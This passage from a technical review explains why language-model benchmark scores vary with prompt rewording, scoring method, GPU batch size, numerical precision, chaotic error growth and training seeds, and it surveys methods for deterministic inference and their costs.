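| Model | BenchDrift: worst | Original | Best | Faghih and colleagues: worst | Original | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 66.9% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
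| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 59.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 52.2% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 93.2% | 96.6% |

*Accuracy on samples of GSM8K problems.*

For the first three models, the original scores nearly match, but the worst cases are 29 to 33 points apart. The number of rewordings could explain much of this gap. If failures were independent, going from 8.4 rewordings to 20 would lower GPT-OSS-20B's worst case from 66.9% to about 42%. But failures tend to occur on the same problems, which makes the drop smaller, so BenchDrift's harsher rewordings probably contribute to the gap too.

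Even the milder worst-case scores may be too low, because some rewordings may have changed the question. Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If the rewording changed the question in the other 7.6%, and these cases were spread at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one such rewording. Almost all the models that scored 94% to 96% on the original wording averaged between 89% and 91% on the rewordings, which is also what we would expect if a few percent of the rewordings were unanswerable or had a different answer.

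When two language models checked the rewordings more strictly, agreement with humans rose to about 97.7%. For GPT-4.1, the share of problems where the original answer was right and the usual answer across the versions was wrong, or vice versa, fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For the older GPT-3.5, it stayed at about 12.7%. Faulty rewordings seem to explain a sizeable part of the apparent instability of strong models, but little of the instability of weak ones.

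### A suspicious score

Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% in BenchDrift, 45 points below its score in the other study, and the choice of problems could not explain nearly so large a gap. In BenchDrift, it beat Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU but scored 40 points lower than that model on GSM8K. In one worked example, it failed three of five rewordings of an arithmetic problem about the price of four apples and two oranges.

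A fault in BenchDrift's set-up is a more likely explanation than a real weakness in school maths. BenchDrift used greedy decoding. Qwen, the model's developer, warns against this when the model reasons before answering, because it can lead to endless repetition. But greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because Faghih and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, and Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% with reasoning switched on. Cut-off answers and marking errors are other possible causes.

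A fault that appears with some wordings and not others would look like drift in both directions, whatever its cause. Qwen3-8B's 40.8% positive drift on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that rewording reveals hidden ability.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Working with older models, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the format of a prompt could move accuracy by up to 76 points (cited by Faghih and colleagues). Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, reworded whole user requests in a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each request, and people reviewed and corrected them. Each model was scored on how often its reply beat one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as the judge. Llama-2-70B-chat won 32.2% of the time with the original requests, 9.4% with the worst version of each and 54.9%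 with the best. Different models rarely had the same worst version. The models in BenchDrift agreed much more about which kinds of rewording lower scores on average, which is a different question from which wording of a particular problem is worst.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the scoring method. On multiple-choice tests, a common method compares the probabilities the model gives to each option and takes the highest, without reading a written answer. For written answers, many programs look for an exact format or string. A model that knows the answer can then lose the point because a reworded instruction leads it to express the answer differently.

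Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that put different instructions and answer formats around the same questions. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, where these existed, and with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent across templates with the judge than with rigid scoring. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same ranking every time, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

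Rigid scoring can work if it is thorough enough. On a maths benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

AI models used as judges also give different ratings when their instructions are reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions to five judge models, which rated replies for qualities such as correctness and clarity. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.89 when a judge repeated the task with the same instructions, but averaged 0.40 when the instructions were reworded. People given the same rewordings reached 0.80. The judges were more consistent on questions of fact than on matters of taste. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a stable result from a judge doesn't show how sensitive the judge itself is.

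This means a tester who changes the judge's instructions between two evaluations can create a difference in scores that has nothing to do with the models under test. It doesn't overturn the result of Hua and colleagues, who also compared their judge with human markers and found close agreement.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

BenchDrift also used a language model as its judge, so rigid scoring can't explain its wide ranges. The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. If a share g of the questions changes from wrong to right and a share l from right to wrong, then

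change in score = g − l, but share of answers that flip = g + l.

Rewording questions can change many answers but barely change the average score if gains and losses are about equal. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model answered 16.9% correctly in their original wording. Scoring each question by the model's most frequent result across versions also gave 16.9%, but 22 questions had gone from right to wrong and 22 others from wrong to right.

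The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* shows the same pattern, though the paper presents the data as evidence of stability. People marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The other 27% flipped between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 48% flipped. Even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the average barely moved, seven of the 50 questions flipped.

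*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about tissue images. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

The gains and losses from rewording don't always cancel out. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, every model's average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also finds that most models score lower on reworded questions. The models may have memorised the original wording during training, although faulty rewordings would also lower scores. Memorisation can't explain why models get some questions right only after rewording.

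### Which range to use

Average accuracy over many wordings, reported with its spread, is the best guide for comparing models or predicting how often a typical user will get a correct answer. The average changes little as the tester adds more rewordings of the same kind. Comparing models requires testing them all on the same wordings. If a program generates the wordings at random, the earlier sampling formulas also apply.

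An average score isn't enough when the same case must always get the same answer, as in medical diagnosis. How often two fair wordings of one question lead to different answers is the useful measure there. A worst-case score can also work if the number of rewordings is fixed and people have checked the rewordings. The worst-case score is more relevant when someone is looking for a wording that makes the system fail, but a determined attacker may find worse wordings than any in the test.

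The best case shows whether a model can solve a problem at all. Users can reach it only if they can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, for example by running a program or checking a proof. Taking the most common answer is not enough. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 had a best case of 85.7%, but its most common result was correct for only 75.1% of questions, slightly below the 76.3% it scored with the original wording.

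Faghih and colleagues also asked models to reword a question before answering it, which raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models on a test of obscure facts. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it declined to answer far less often.

### Newer models

Larger models and those that reason before answering tend to be more stable. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B correctly answered all 137 problems from one maths benchmark in their original wording, and 94.2% of them in every wording. Its worst case on GSM8K was only 72.8%, though faulty rewordings may be part of the reason.

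Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. They wrote five rewordings of each task and divided the accuracy on these by the accuracy on the original, capping the result at 1. Sensitivity to wording varied widely between models, and the newest ones generally did modestly better. Because this ratio compares averages, an agent still gets a perfect 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed. The share of tasks whose outcome changes with rewording could therefore be higher than these results suggest.

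*Brittlebench* (2026) likewise finds that the wording still affects the scores of frontier models, with or without reasoning, and can change their ranking.

Changes to the rest of the prompt can have larger effects. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It scored 53.9% on 154 clauses when the prompt included worked examples, because it answered "yes" almost every time. Without the examples, it scored 92.9% on the same clauses.

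## How hardware, batch size and numerical precision change results

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on another GPU, or on the same GPU a few minutes later. Testers often try to prevent this with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. But the scores can still change slightly from run to run, sometimes enough to put a different token first.

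### From rounding to a different text

Floating-point addition keeps a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added, as explained in the section on proving bounds. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds by up to one part in 256. That is coarser than half precision (FP16) and far coarser than single precision (FP32). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a BF16 result, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that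 also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

A language model computes very long sums, and GPU programs split them among many small processors. The split depends on the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum a + b + c + d on two processors. If the batch contains one such sum, the processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d), because one would otherwise be idle. If the batch contains four, each processor computes whole sums as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two results differ.

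The type and number of GPUs also affect the results. Different chips can do the same arithmetic in different ways, and a model spread over four GPUs has to combine partial sums from four sources instead of two.

These differences shift the scores of the candidates for the next token. If no score moves by more than δ, the top token can change only when its lead is at most 2δ, because it can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two tokens swapped places at step 280 because one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5. This was the smallest possible change, since BF16 has no values between those two scores.

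A lead in probability that looks safe can come from a small difference in scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, the lead in the first run corresponds to a score difference of ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, which is the gap between 24.5 and 24.625.

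After a flip, the model continues from a different text, so the rest usually differs as well. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After it, most answers differed again almost at once. (The next section covers how small errors grow inside the model.)

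### Why the load on a server matters

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this effect to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. For a given batch, the programs that generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order, but that order changes with the batch size. Many other explanations, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, attribute the effect to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, with the GPU adding their results as they arrive. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even though many processors work on it in parallel.

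The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the GPU programs added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

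Varying batch size seems to be the main reason the same prompt gives different results on shared servers, but it isn't the only one. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt four times on an H100 GPU with a batch size of one and got two different texts. The default program for the model's attention step caused the difference, and all runs matched once the researchers disabled it.

AI-written GPU programs can also give results that depend on the batch. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 such programs and confirmed the problem in 19. One split a sum into a number of pieces that depended on the batch size. The usual tests don't catch this because they check only speed and whether the result is close to correct. Adding a check for batch dependence while AI agents wrote new programs raised the share that passed from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the programs kept 91.8% of their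 speed gain.

### Twelve ways to run the same exam

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models with greedy decoding on two GPU types (L40S and A100), with two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They tested all 12 combinations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The output limit was 32,768 tokens for the two models that reason at length before answering and 2,048 for the other two.

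| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

*Standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points.*

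AIME'24, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. MATH500 has 500 problems, so gains and losses offset each other more. But the individual responses were hardly more stable on MATH500. In BF16, 99.6% of the first model's responses differed in wording between settings.

If each of the 30 AIME answers were an independent draw with a 45% chance of being right, the score's standard deviation would be √(0.45 × 0.55/30), or 9.1 percentage points. The first model's BF16 scores varied by about that much, so its greedy runs were roughly as noisy as independent draws.

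The individual scores on A100 GPUs show the range.

| A100 setting | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, BF16 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Four GPUs, BF16 | 43.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Two or four GPUs, FP32 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

*Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24.*

In BF16, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems, a range of almost 17 percentage points. The corner rule from the first section would not detect any of this variation, because a tester who tried only the smallest setting (two GPUs, batch of 8) and the largest (four GPUs, batch of 32) would get 46.7% both times.

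The range across all 12 settings was even wider. On four L40S GPUs, changing only the batch size produced three scores with a standard deviation of 13.47 points. With three scores, that means the best and worst were at least 23.3 points, or seven problems, apart.

Yuan and colleagues found that the probabilities of individual tokens fluctuated slightly more on A100 than on L40S GPUs, and less with larger batches. But they found no clear trend in accuracy, because most fluctuations don't change which token the model picks, and many changed tokens don't affect the final answer. A tester therefore can't tell in advance which setting will give the lowest score.

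### Changed answers behind a stable average

Hardware and number formats can also change individual answers with little effect on the overall score. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA in BF16, FP16 and INT8, an 8-bit format. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, so it starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the three formats was only 0.06 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 0.23 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

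Individual answers still changed. One question asked what is most likely in regions where the prevailing winds blow from the ocean to the shore. The model chose "frequent hurricanes" in INT8 and "cold temperatures" in the other two formats. The correct answer was heavier rainfall, so the model scored zero in all three. Counting gains and losses, as in the section on rewording, would also miss this change because both answers were wrong. A tester has to compare the answers themselves to detect it.

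Fang and colleagues also report "sample-level" standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.5. They calculated these across different questions within one setting, so they aren't evidence of extreme instability. Any set of right-or-wrong marks that is 73% right has a standard deviation of about 0.44, even if no answer ever changes.

If a model controls other software, a change in its output can change what that software does. Qi and colleagues report that regrouping the batch changed which function call the model wrote for two of 188 requests.

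### Ways to make the output repeatable

Developers want repeatable output for debugging, comparing models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway because the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them computed slightly different numbers. Training ran smoothly when the numbers matched exactly or when the researchers corrected for the mismatch.

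One remedy is to compute in FP32, which keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16. Its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller, so far fewer near-ties can flip. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and the AIME'24 score with it was also 43.3% in all six A100 settings. Neither method guarantees identical texts. On the hardest programming problems in the study, 24% of the first model's FP32 texts still differed between settings.

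Batch-invariant programs still make rounding errors, but they make the same ones whatever the batch size. For the sum of four numbers, such a program might always compute (a + b) + (c + d). This makes them slower, because a way of dividing the work that keeps every processor busy with one request is inefficient with a hundred. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this method in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different texts per test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. This mode can also make random sampling repeatable by tying the random numbers to each request.

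DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using two GPU programs for the attention step to reduce the loss of speed. The first handles each text on a single processor. The second spreads a text over several processors when some would otherwise be idle, but adds numbers in the same order as the first.

Fixing the batch shape lets a system keep the ordinary, faster programs, because most of them add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, regardless of what the other requests contain. CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone and then generates text in batches of 256 places, filling any empty places with padding. BlockLock processes several prompts together, but keeps the batch size constant and, in its main version, pads each prompt to a fixed width.

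LLM-42 instead checks the text after generating it. The server generates tokens normally, then recomputes them in fixed-length stretches. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. MarginGate, another system that Zhao and colleagues describe, saves work by checking only where the top token's lead over the runner-up is small enough for a rounding error to reverse it.

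### What repeatability costs

| Method | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | Twice the time and memory of BF16 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant programs, early version | 62% more time | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Batch-invariant programs in SGLang | 24% to 55% more time | LMSYS |
| Batch-invariant programs in vLLM | 118% to 150% more time | Qi and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant programs in DeepSeek-V4 | "Negligible" for attention during text generation | *DeepSeek-V4* |
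| Fixed shapes, CoRun | 15% to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant vLLM | Zhao and colleagues |
| Fixed shapes, BlockLock | 5% to 7% more time on average than ordinary vLLM | Qi and colleagues |
| Checking with rollback, LLM-42 | Grows with the share of requests that need it | Gond and colleagues |

*vLLM, like SGLang, is a program for running language models on servers.*

These figures come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so they don't give a reliable ranking. Tests of CoRun show how much the workload matters. Zhao and colleagues tested it mainly with many simultaneous requests, which kept most of its 256 places in use. Qi and colleagues tested a similar system with only four requests, and it took more than three times as long as BlockLock. BlockLock's slowdown also varies, and for one group of code-editing requests it took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

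Batch-invariant programs slow every request in a batch, even when only one needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang and measured a total of 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the total fell to 415. LLM-42 avoids this because it checks only the requests that need repeatable output.

DeepSeek-AI gives no measurements for its claim of negligible overhead, which covers only one part of the computation. It says its matrix multiplication programs match or beat the usual method in most major scenarios. If that is right, much of the slowdown elsewhere comes from programs that nobody has optimised yet, and LMSYS attributes most of its own slowdown to the same cause. But DeepSeek-AI wrote its programs for its own models, and other developers would have to do similar work for theirs.

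The evidence for each method also varies in strength. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun on 32 prompts per model, with answers of at most eight tokens. This test is weak because differences can appear much later, as in the texts about Feynman, which first differed at token 103. Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical proof, but it assumes that every GPU program involved adds numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape.

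### A repeatable score can still be unusual

Most of these guarantees apply to one fixed set-up. CoRun's doesn't cover changes in GPU type, number of GPUs, number format or software version, and BlockLock's also requires the same batch size. Zhao and colleagues describe tree-based programs that can extend batch invariance to different numbers of GPUs by always combining partial sums in the same pattern. Two laboratories with different GPUs can still get different scores, even if each laboratory's score is perfectly repeatable.

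Determinism reduces the observed range to a single point, which could lie anywhere in the true range. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in every A100 setting. Four of the six BF16 scores were higher and one was lower. With tokens sampled partly at random, the same FP32 model averaged about 54% over 64 runs. Rounding doesn't explain that gap, since deterministic and random token selection can differ in quality. But a tester who knew only the 43.3% score would underestimate how often the model solves these problems with random sampling.

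Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several random runs and reporting error bars, and suggest FP32 for a single greedy run. In BF16, averages over 64 random runs ranged from 54.2% to 55.2% across the six A100 settings, compared with 36.7% to 53.3% for single greedy runs. Using 64 runs takes 64 times as much compute, but it averages over many outcomes of the near-ties, whereas a deterministic system repeats the same outcome every time.

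## How tiny differences grow into different outputs

Each step of text generation or training uses the results of earlier steps, so a rounding error in one step can affect all the later ones. How far ahead anyone can predict the result depends on whether these errors grow, and how fast.

### Exponential growth

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points move apart exponentially. If they begin a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

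d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt),

until they are as far apart as the system allows. The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of a tiny difference per step. If λ is negative, differences shrink. A system is usually called chaotic if λ is positive and its path stays within limits without settling into a repeating cycle.

Solving for t gives ln(d/d₀)/λ steps. With λ = 0.1, an error of 10⁻⁷, close to the rounding error of a 32-bit number, reaches 10⁻² after about 115 steps. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rounding error of a 64-bit number, takes about 322 steps. The second error is a billion times smaller, but the system stays predictable for less than three times as long, because each extra decimal digit adds only about 23 steps.

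### Rounding inside a single pass

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) looked for such growth within one pass through a language model, the computation that produces a single token. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers shifted the embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by tiny amounts and measured how much this changed the last list of numbers the model computes before scoring the possible next tokens.

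They describe three regimes. In the stable regime, the shift is so small that rounding removes it and the output stays identical to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, rounding does not remove the shift, and rounding errors determine how far the output moves. In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors.

Islam and colleagues measure instability by dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions from TruthfulQA, this ratio averaged 8.8 million, but its median was zero. They acknowledge that the huge ratios come from dividing rare jumps by tiny steps. A kitchen scale that shows whole grams behaves similarly. Adding a millionth of a gram usually does nothing but occasionally moves the display by a full gram, a ratio of a million, although the display is never far wrong. The model's output moved by at most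 0.015 in that experiment and by less than 0.0004 in the other three. The top token's average lead over the runner-up was 0.54 and fell no lower than 0.50.

They also adjusted the input "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens were almost tied, then changed it in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ and mapped which token ranked first. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and each map broke into hundreds of separate regions. The maps show that rounding can decide a near-tie, but they don't measure how often near-ties occur.

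Another of their experiments suggests that the model's underlying formula isn't especially sensitive. A single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, although the formula allows at most 615 for tiny changes to that input. Averaging over 100 slightly different inputs brought the estimate down to about 600, so the excess came from rounding. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical chaos explains reported failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several AI agents, but they didn't test any.

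In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how larger shifts pass through a model's layers. The difference grew in the first few layers, levelled off and shrank again in the last ones. In the middle layers it was almost exactly proportional to the original shift, down to a floor set by 16-bit rounding.

### A feedback loop that can be chaotic

A Lyapunov exponent describes a repeating process, not a single pass through a model. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, built a repeating process from released language models. Normally, a model outputs one token, which becomes its next input. In this loop, the next input is instead an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one.

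The loop's behaviour depends on the temperature, which controls how widely the probability spreads over the tokens, and on a fixed vector that Jones added inside the network. At some settings the loop repeats a phrase such as "is it is it", and at others it does not repeat. Jones ran loops of both kinds twice from the same start, changing only how the GPU grouped them into batches.

| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Periodic loops that separated |
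|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

*In the smallest model, a pair counts as separated if the two runs came to differ by more than 1% within 1,500 steps.*

In the smallest model, the chaotic loops separated at about the step their Lyapunov exponents implied. When Jones kept the shape of the computation fixed, the two runs were identical in every case. These results come from 64-bit arithmetic. In BF16, almost all loops of both kinds separated within a step or two, because a single rounding error can reach 0.4% and needs little growth to pass 1%.

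The loops also show how loose a bound based on slopes can be. The limits for successive steps multiply, as they do for the layers of a network. In one set of chaotic loops, the largest possible stretch in a single step was typically a factor of about 20, but actual differences grew by a factor of only about 1.35 per step, because the direction that one step stretches most is usually not the direction that the next step stretches most. The single-step bound also allowed growth in every periodic loop, so it couldn't be used to distinguish periodic loops from chaotic ones. Bounds on blocks of 32 steps were much closer to the true rate.

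A much stronger guarantee is sometimes possible for periodic loops. Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that some loops in the smallest model pull nearby states back towards the same repeating cycle. Such a proof holds for every later step.

### Ordinary text stays the same, then jumps

Ordinary generation differs from this loop because the model chooses one token at each step and reads a growing text. Choosing a token works like very coarse rounding. If the difference between two runs is too small to change the choice, both read back the same token, but a slightly larger difference can put a different token into the text.

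Jaca and colleagues studied this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using greedy decoding. They shifted the prompt's embeddings by 0.0005 or less and tracked the model's internal states. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both runs produced identical tokens at first, and the difference between their internal states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the difference between the states grew abruptly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers also counted the tokens before the first difference. They interpret the results as signs of chaos, but without smooth growth, a Lyapunov exponent can't predict when two outputs will diverge.

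The shift in the prompt can still matter hundreds of tokens later because the model keeps reading the prompt. Jaca and colleagues tested this by letting the model read only a window of recent tokens. The texts never diverged with a window of one token, but they diverged almost at once with slightly larger windows. With medium windows they again never diverged, because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window. With large windows they diverged after a delay. Because the effect of window size is not monotone, a tester who tried only one token and a medium window would have seen no divergence at all.

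Greater precision could also help more here than in a chaotic loop. If texts diverge only at near-ties, making rounding errors ten times smaller should make the near-ties that they can flip about ten times rarer, so the texts should match for about ten times as long. Measured gains are smaller. BF16 texts often match for hundreds of tokens, and FP32 errors are about 65,000 times smaller, so by this estimate FP32 texts should match for millions of tokens. But in the hardest programming test by Yuan and colleagues, 24% of FP32 texts differed between settings within the limit of 32,768 tokens. Errors probably also build up as the text grows.

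Jones measured how often such differences change the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 256 GSM8K problems in batches of 16 prompts and again in batches of 8. With greedy decoding, 2.3% of its answers changed. With Soft Thinking, a published method in which the model reads back averaged embeddings, 21% changed, but the model also got most of these problems wrong.

In three reasoning models that picked tokens at random, regrouping the batches changed between 10% and 22% of the answers. All 132 changes occurred where at least one of the two runs reached a token limit, and none occurred in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits. When one of the models got a larger budget, 17% of its answers still changed, so it remains unclear how often rounding changes an answer when a model has enough room to finish.

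### Training from almost the same start

Training is a much longer feedback process. A network's parameters, or weights, start as random numbers, and each training step adjusts them using a small batch of examples. The next step starts from the adjusted weights. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice with identical settings, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.1%.

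Rounding on a GPU can make training runs diverge, just as changing the starting weights can. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that training runs on a CPU gave identical predictions once all random choices were fixed, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), a classifier was trained 50 times with the same seed, and its accuracy had a standard deviation 74% as large as with 50 different seeds.

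Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested when training is most sensitive to small changes. They paused the training of an image classifier, made two copies, changed one slightly and trained both with the same data and random choices. To see whether the copies had reached different solutions, they mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. The mixtures would work about as well as the originals if the copies had found essentially the same solution, but much worse if a "barrier" separated them.

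Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same kind of change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, produced one. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the simple formula for chaos doesn't describe this process either. A wider, shallower network and a slower start to training reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it.

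Summers and Dinneen found a much longer sensitive period. Final accuracy varied almost as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when they introduced it at the start. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else equal, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training.

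Networks that have already learned a general task are usually far more stable during further training. However, Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made the language models BERT and OLMo more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning.

### Different models, nearly the same score

Two runs can produce very different models with almost equal average scores. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of their classifier for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.2 points whether they varied the starting weights, the order of the data or only the GPU's rounding. Yet any two copies disagreed on 10% to 11% of the test images. By the k/N rule from the first section, that much disagreement could shift the score by more than ten points, but almost all of the gains and losses cancelled out.

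*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) measured this cancellation by training a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were only 1.4 percentage points apart. Results on individual images were much less predictable. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Both were classified correctly in 21.8% of the runs, close to the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent.

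If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the score over n images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For Jordan's classifier, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Almost all of the variation therefore came from luck on these particular images. Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind would vary by only 0.033 points. Choosing the best seed is almost useless, since the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

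With only two classes, a tester can estimate the variance of the test score between runs from the average error rate alone. Suppose 30% of runs label certain images "cat", and 30% of those images really are cats. A run is wrong on such an image with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the variance of a single answer is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, half the error rate. If the two percentages match like this throughout a test of n images, the variance of the score is about the error rate divided by 2n. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. The rule closely fitted 511 two-class tasks, but it applies only when the underlying quality hardly varies between runs.

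| Training | Variation on the test set | Estimated variation in true accuracy |
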